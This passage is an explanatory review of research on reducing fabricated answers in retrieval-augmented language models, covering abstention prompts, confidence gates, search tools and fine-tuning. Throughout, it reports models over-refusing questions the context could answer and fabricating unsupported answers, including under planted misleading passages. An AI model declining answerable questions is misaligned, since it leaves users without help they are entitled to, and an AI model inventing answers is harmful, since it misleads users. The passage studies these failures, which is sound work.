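The instruction made almost no difference to Gemini or Claude. It cut DeepSeek's fabrications by a third with very little downside. GPT-5 mini's fabrications fell by more than half, but the model also found fewer of the facts that were in the text.

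The loss of correct answers grew with the length of the text. At GPT-5 mini's limit of 272,000 tokens, the instruction reduced fabrication from 27% to 10%, but the model also found fewer of the stated facts, 72% instead of 89%. At these rates, if a user asked 1,000 questions about a text of that length and 100 of them had no answer in it, the instruction would prevent 17 fabricated answers and lose 153 correct ones.

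Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the loss to over-refusal, which they warn can make a model look more faithful than it is. The grader gave no points for refusals or wrong answers, so the scores don't show how much of the loss came from each. But only the instruction changed, so over-refusal is the likely cause.

The experiment also can't show which part of the instruction worked. The longer prompt told the model not to invent information and gave it a phrase for abstaining. The standard prompt did neither and encouraged the model to infer an answer.

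### Missing evidence and planted answers

An instruction to abstain when the context is insufficient can work well when the answer is missing and still fail when the context contains a wrong one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared the two cases using the same questions. He tested three small open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each question came with five passages, in one of several conditions:

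- **Supportive:** all five passages came from the pages that answer the question.
- **Missing:** all five were highly ranked search results that did not contain the answer.
- **Planted:** one passage originally contained the answer, but a program had replaced it with a wrong one. The other four did not contain the answer.

The baseline prompt told the model to answer using only the context. A second prompt added that the model should abstain if the context lacked enough information, and a third asked it to analyse whether the context was sufficient before deciding whether to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

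| Prompt | Missing | Planted | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.2 | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if insufficient | 0.3 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Analyse, then decide | 0.0 | 37.8 | 78.5 |

The instruction almost eliminated answers when the evidence was missing, but the baseline rate was only 6.2%. Most of those baseline answers came from Phi-4-mini on one question set, where it answered 26.7% of the questions. The instruction reduced this to 1.0%, but it also reduced the share that Phi answered with supportive passages from 89% to 56%. The difference between Phi's two abstention rates fell from about 0.62 to 0.55, so the instruction made Phi more cautious but no better at distinguishing missing evidence from supportive passages. The comparison is approximate because the missing-evidence figures cover only the questions for which a wrong answer could be planted.

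With supportive passages, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions. The models lost about 173 correct answers but avoided about 205 wrong ones (54% of the 378).

A passage with a planted answer, such as a wrong opening date for the footbridge, still counts as sufficient context, so a model that repeats the answer is not confabulating. The model is also unlikely to notice the error if it doesn't know the right answer, and without passages the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly. Setiawan concludes that prompts of this kind make a model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is true.

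Across all the methods he tested, the models gave 2,350 answers when a wrong one was planted. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted value, 36.2% gave another wrong value, and 4.3% were right. The roughly 850 answers with another wrong value are closer to the footbridge failure, although some of those values may have come from the remaining passages.

### What an explicit option does

All of these prompts, including the baseline, ended with a form for the reply. The software allowed only "answer" or "abstain" in the form's first field, "decision".

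Such a form makes the model choose between answering and abstaining before it writes any part of a date. It also shows that abstaining is acceptable and that some questions may call for it. This probably helps explain why the models rarely answered without evidence even under the baseline prompt, but the study had no version without the form to confirm it.

The form may also have made the third prompt less effective. The "reasoning" field came last, so the model had to commit to a decision before writing its reasoning. The small benefit from asking for analysis is therefore weak evidence about how much reasoning can help.

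A model may not abstain even when given the option. In *MISLEADQA*, the models could always choose "Insufficient information", but when a related statement was present, they rarely did so until they were given a strict instruction on when to choose it.

A model that does well when given an explicit "not stated" option may still confabulate on ordinary requests. A company that extracts data from contracts can add this option to every field. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks when the parties signed it offers no such option, and the question suggests that there is a date to find. A test with the option shows whether the model can recognize a missing answer when prompted to consider the possibility. Testers also need to ask the question the way a user would, to see whether the model recognizes a missing answer unprompted.

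*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* reports that prompts intended to restrict models to the supplied documents made some models refuse too often and others answer too readily.

### Confidence and a sufficiency label

Software outside the model can decide whether to show its answer. Withholding every answer given with insufficient context would also remove correct answers from memory, so Joren and colleagues combine a sufficiency label with the model's confidence, in a method they call selective generation:

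1. The model answers the question from the retrieved passages.
2. The system estimates the model's confidence. For open-weight models, it samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether an answer is correct. For proprietary models, where so many requests would cost too much, it asks for the two most likely answers with their probabilities.
3. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. It reads the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and one sufficient chunk is enough.
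4. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier answers, combines the confidence and the label to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong.
5. If the risk is above a chosen threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise it shows the answer.

Suppose the fitted formula is:

> risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2 − 4 × confidence − 1.5 × label

The label is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient context. These coefficients and the confidence figures in the table are made up. The table uses a threshold of 30%.

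| Answer | Confidence | Context | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931", estimated for the footbridge | 40% | Insufficient | 60% | Abstain |
| "1889", remembered for the Eiffel Tower | 90% | Insufficient | 17% | Answer |
| "12 May 1931", found in a long document | 40% | Sufficient | 25% | Answer |

The system keeps the remembered year and withholds the estimate, although neither passage contains the answer. But if the model were 90% confident in an invented "3 September 1931", the system would show it, as it does the Eiffel Tower answer. The method therefore depends on the model being less confident when it invents something. It is also unsuitable for an editor who wants answers only from the text, because it is designed to show answers from memory.

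Reading in chunks could also lead FLAMe to label a context insufficient when it supports an answer. For example, if one chunk contains the year work began, 1929, and another contains how long it took, exactly two years, neither chunk is sufficient alone.

Joren and colleagues compared the combined method with a threshold on confidence alone. They measured coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. On HotpotQA, the sufficiency label improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by over 5 percentage points at about 70% coverage. That is 35 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions, with the same number of abstentions. Gemma 2 27B gained over 10 points on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, the regression gave the label no weight for Gemma, so adding it made no difference.

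These results come from 2024 models. At 70% coverage, the system declines 30% of the questions, but coverage alone doesn't measure over-refusal, which is declining questions that the context could have answered.

### An instruction and a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with an automatic gate. The gate needs only the model's replies and the context, so it also works with proprietary models. It calculates a "support deficit" from three measures, each between 0 and 1:

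> S = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

A is the share of three generated answers that agree with the majority. P is the overlap between the answer and the answer to a rephrased question. C is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the context. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. The combined system abstains if the model declines or the gate blocks its answer.

The gate can catch invented answers that vary, but not consistent ones. If the model invents a different footbridge date each time, A is 0.33 and P might be 0.3. In "The Calder Street footbridge opened on 3 September 1931", three of the seven content words ("Calder", "Street" and "footbridge") appear in the answer-removed passage, so C is 0.43. S is then 0.65, and the gate blocks the answer. If the model gives the same date every time, A and P are both 1, S falls to 0.19, and the gate lets the date through. This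 would happen even if none of the answer's words came from the passage, because S would still be only 0.33.

Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten in each of five groups. In one group, which closely resembles the footbridge test, the context is on the right topic but lacks the answer. On those ten questions, GPT-4o mini gave three unsupported answers without protection, two with the gate alone, and none with the instruction alone or the combined system.

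The paper concludes that neither mechanism is enough by itself, but the 50-question test gives little support for adding the gate. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the combined system got the same overall scores as the instruction alone. Both mistakenly abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combined system had two unsupported or wrong answers in 50, compared with three for the instruction alone.

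The gate was more useful in a separate test of 100 questions without any context. When told to abstain, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on only 62 questions, while the gate blocked its answers to all 100. This suggests that a gate could help with a model that follows instructions poorly. But the test had no answerable questions and counted even true answers as failures, so it doesn't measure how many good answers a gate would block.

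### Comparing the answer with memory

Setiawan also tested two checks meant to catch planted answers. In both, the model answers once with the passages and once from memory. If it declines to answer from memory, or gives that answer a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer based on the passages. Otherwise, one check abstains if the two answers differ, and the other uses a separate program to test whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

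| Method | Answered with a planted answer | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check passages for contradictions | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The first check cut answers to planted questions by about two-thirds, but when the passages supported an answer, the models also answered fewer than half as many questions as before. The models' memory was often wrong, so the comparison rejected correct answers from the passages. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not methods ready for use.

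These checks would do little to catch an invented date for the footbridge. A model with no memory of the bridge should decline to answer when asked without the passage, and the system would then keep whatever date the model gave with the passage. If the model invented the same date both times, the agreement would count, under the first check, as a reason to show that date.

### Searches that can come back empty

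A search tool can also make a missing answer easier to notice. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave the same search agent two tools. The hybrid tool takes an ordinary search query and matches passages by both keywords and meaning. The logical tool lets the agent require or exclude words and search for exact phrases, and it returns only passages that meet those conditions.

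To test missing answers, they removed the passages that supported the answers to 400 questions in each of three datasets. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-Plus. These are the averages:

| Result | Hybrid search | Logical search |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Wrong answer | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Correct answer despite the removal | 10.5% | 9.0% |

Wrong answers fell from about 154 to 99 over the 1,200 questions. Neither version had a separate check for whether to refuse, so the comparison shows the effect of the search tool.

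Zeng and colleagues suggest that failed logical searches give a clearer signal. If the agent requires both "Calder Street footbridge" and "opened", and no passage contains both, the search returns nothing. A similarity search would probably return the page on the bridge's construction again, which looks relevant and contains a date.

An empty result can also mislead the agent. The missing page might call it "the Calder Street bridge", or say that the mayor "inaugurated" it. The agent would then have to try other words before concluding that the answer was missing. With intact collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages, average accuracy was 78.4% with logical search and 80.7% with hybrid search. On one dataset, MuSiQue, accuracy was 59.5% with logical search and 66.2% with hybrid search. With a much larger Wikipedia collection, the two averages were almost equal. Accuracy doesn't separate refusals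 from wrong answers, so these figures only roughly indicate how much logical search increases over-refusal. Logical search also works better with stronger models, because the agent has to write precise queries. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, was about 3 points less accurate with it than with hybrid search.

### Why the unanswerable examples matter

A developer can also train the model to abstain, but if the unanswerable examples are too easy, it may learn to abstain only when the passage is off topic. Suppose the developer pairs the footbridge question with a passage on beekeeping and labels the pair "unanswerable". The model can get this right by detecting the change of topic, which would not train it to abstain when the passage is about the bridge but lacks the date.

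Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed how large this problem can be. They trained T5-XL, an older language model, on answerable questions and on questions paired with random passages. They then repeated the training with added unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, which are paired with paragraphs on the same subject as the question.

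For the test, ChatGPT wrote short passages that discussed the question without answering it. For example, the passage for a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* praises the actor's performance without naming him. Other passages included the answer but discussed something unrelated to the question. The table shows how often T5-XL abstained.

| Test passage | Trained with random passages | SQuAD 2.0 questions added |
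|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Discusses the question, lacks the answer | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Names the answer in another context | 68.1% | 100.0% |

A tester who used only random passages would have rated the two versions about the same, even though one almost never abstained when the passage was relevant.

The near-perfect results in the last column have two limits. Abdumalikov and colleagues do not report how often the model declined answerable questions after the extra training, so some of the improvement could be general caution. The Joffrey passage is also easier than the footbridge passage because it names no other actor that a model could mistake for the answer, while the footbridge passage still includes 1929.

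In the same paper, a version of T5-XL trained only on questions that had answers abstained on just 0.4% of unanswerable questions whose passages discussed the question and then separately mentioned the answer. It usually copied that answer, but in 26.5% of cases it gave one that appeared nowhere in the passage.

### Fine-tuning that reduced abstention

Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not always help. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, using three versions of the data. The first kept every reference answer. The second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know". The third replaced 400 answers to questions whose context the automatic rater had labelled insufficient.

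| Training, tested on Musique | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

With either set of "I don't know" examples, the model abstained slightly more often than with the reference answers alone, but still much less than before fine-tuning. It also gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones. The results on HotpotQA were similar, with abstention falling from 9.2% to 2.0% in the third version.

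The third version may have failed because most of the questions with insufficient context still had ordinary answers. The context was sufficient for only 44% of questions in the HotpotQA data used for training, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 sampled questions would have had insufficient context. The researchers changed the answers to 400 of these, so about 720 examples still trained the model to answer without enough information.

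The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to keep by its share of right answers, which gives no credit for abstaining. Training was also unstable, and results varied widely between saved versions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, but it shows that a few hundred "I don't know" examples may not be enough when other examples teach the opposite.

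### Learning from pairs of replies

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* introduces Trust-Align, a form of preference training that uses a good and a bad reply to the same question and documents.

The researchers began with about 10,000 questions and combined each with relevant and irrelevant documents. For unanswerable cases, they chose documents that resembled the ones with the answer but did not contain it, which avoids the weakness of random passages. If the documents lack the answer, the good reply is a refusal and the bad one is an answer. If they contain the answer, the good reply gives it with citations.

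To find realistic bad replies, researchers ran a fine-tuned Llama 2 model on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. About 40,000 of its replies had faults, including 13,067 answers where it should have refused and 8,786 refusals where it should have answered. The final training set consisted of 19,000 of the more severe cases. It included both answerable and unanswerable questions, so the model trained on it had examples of both over-refusal and unsupported answers to learn from.

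For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports 24, 48 and 46 percentage points more correct refusals on three question sets than with FRONT, a rival training method. Part of that advantage may come from choosing FRONT as the comparison, because its developers focused on citations and did not measure refusals.

The paper's main measure of refusal accounts for over-refusal by averaging two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones. On QAMPARI, where 705 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, a model that refused everything would score 0.83 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.41. By this measure, Trust-Align outperformed the competing methods in all 27 combinations of model family and dataset. Answer correctness improved less consistently, rising for all nine models on QAMPARI but for only five of nine on ELI5 and two of nine on ASQA. Some of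 this may be because models gave fewer answers from memory, which the method discourages.

### Giving abstention its own reward

Reinforcement learning can favour abstention without labelling any question unanswerable. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained models with a two-level reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

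The training used GRPO, which compares the rewards of replies to the same question. If one reply to the footbridge question invents a date and another abstains, the two-level reward gives both −1 and favours neither, while the three-level reward favours the abstention.

Training can reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains occasionally, because when every reply in a group gives a wrong date, there is no abstention to reward.

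The table shows average results on four question sets when the models were given retrieved documents. The abstention rates are what remains after subtracting the rates of right and wrong answers.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
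| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-level reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-level reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The three-level reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds compared with the untrained models. Llama also gave more right answers than it did before training, while Qwen gave slightly fewer. Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward avoided between three and four wrong answers for every right answer lost. Users who care most about avoiding errors would probably accept that tradeoff, but users who can easily check an answer might not.

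Wei and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning. They asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if none of its answers was correct. This reduced wrong answers much less, from 54.1% to 48.8% for Llama and from 46.5% to 35.6% for Qwen. The training examples depended on what the model could answer, unlike those in the Mistral experiment.

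The three-level reward gives a point for a true answer from memory even if the documents don't contain it, whereas Trust-Align would train the model to refuse. Trust-Align suits a guidebook editor who needs the documents to support the Eiffel Tower's opening year, while the three-level reward suits a tourist who just wants to know the year.

The averages also don't show whether the models abstained on the right questions. On MuSiQue, Llama abstained 69% of the time after training with the three-level reward and was right 15% of the time. After training with the two-level reward, it was right on 26% of the same questions. So Llama answered at least 11% of the questions correctly after two-level training but not after three-level training. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and others may have been in the retrieved documents. To separate the two, a tester would have to divide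 the questions by whether the documents contained the answer.
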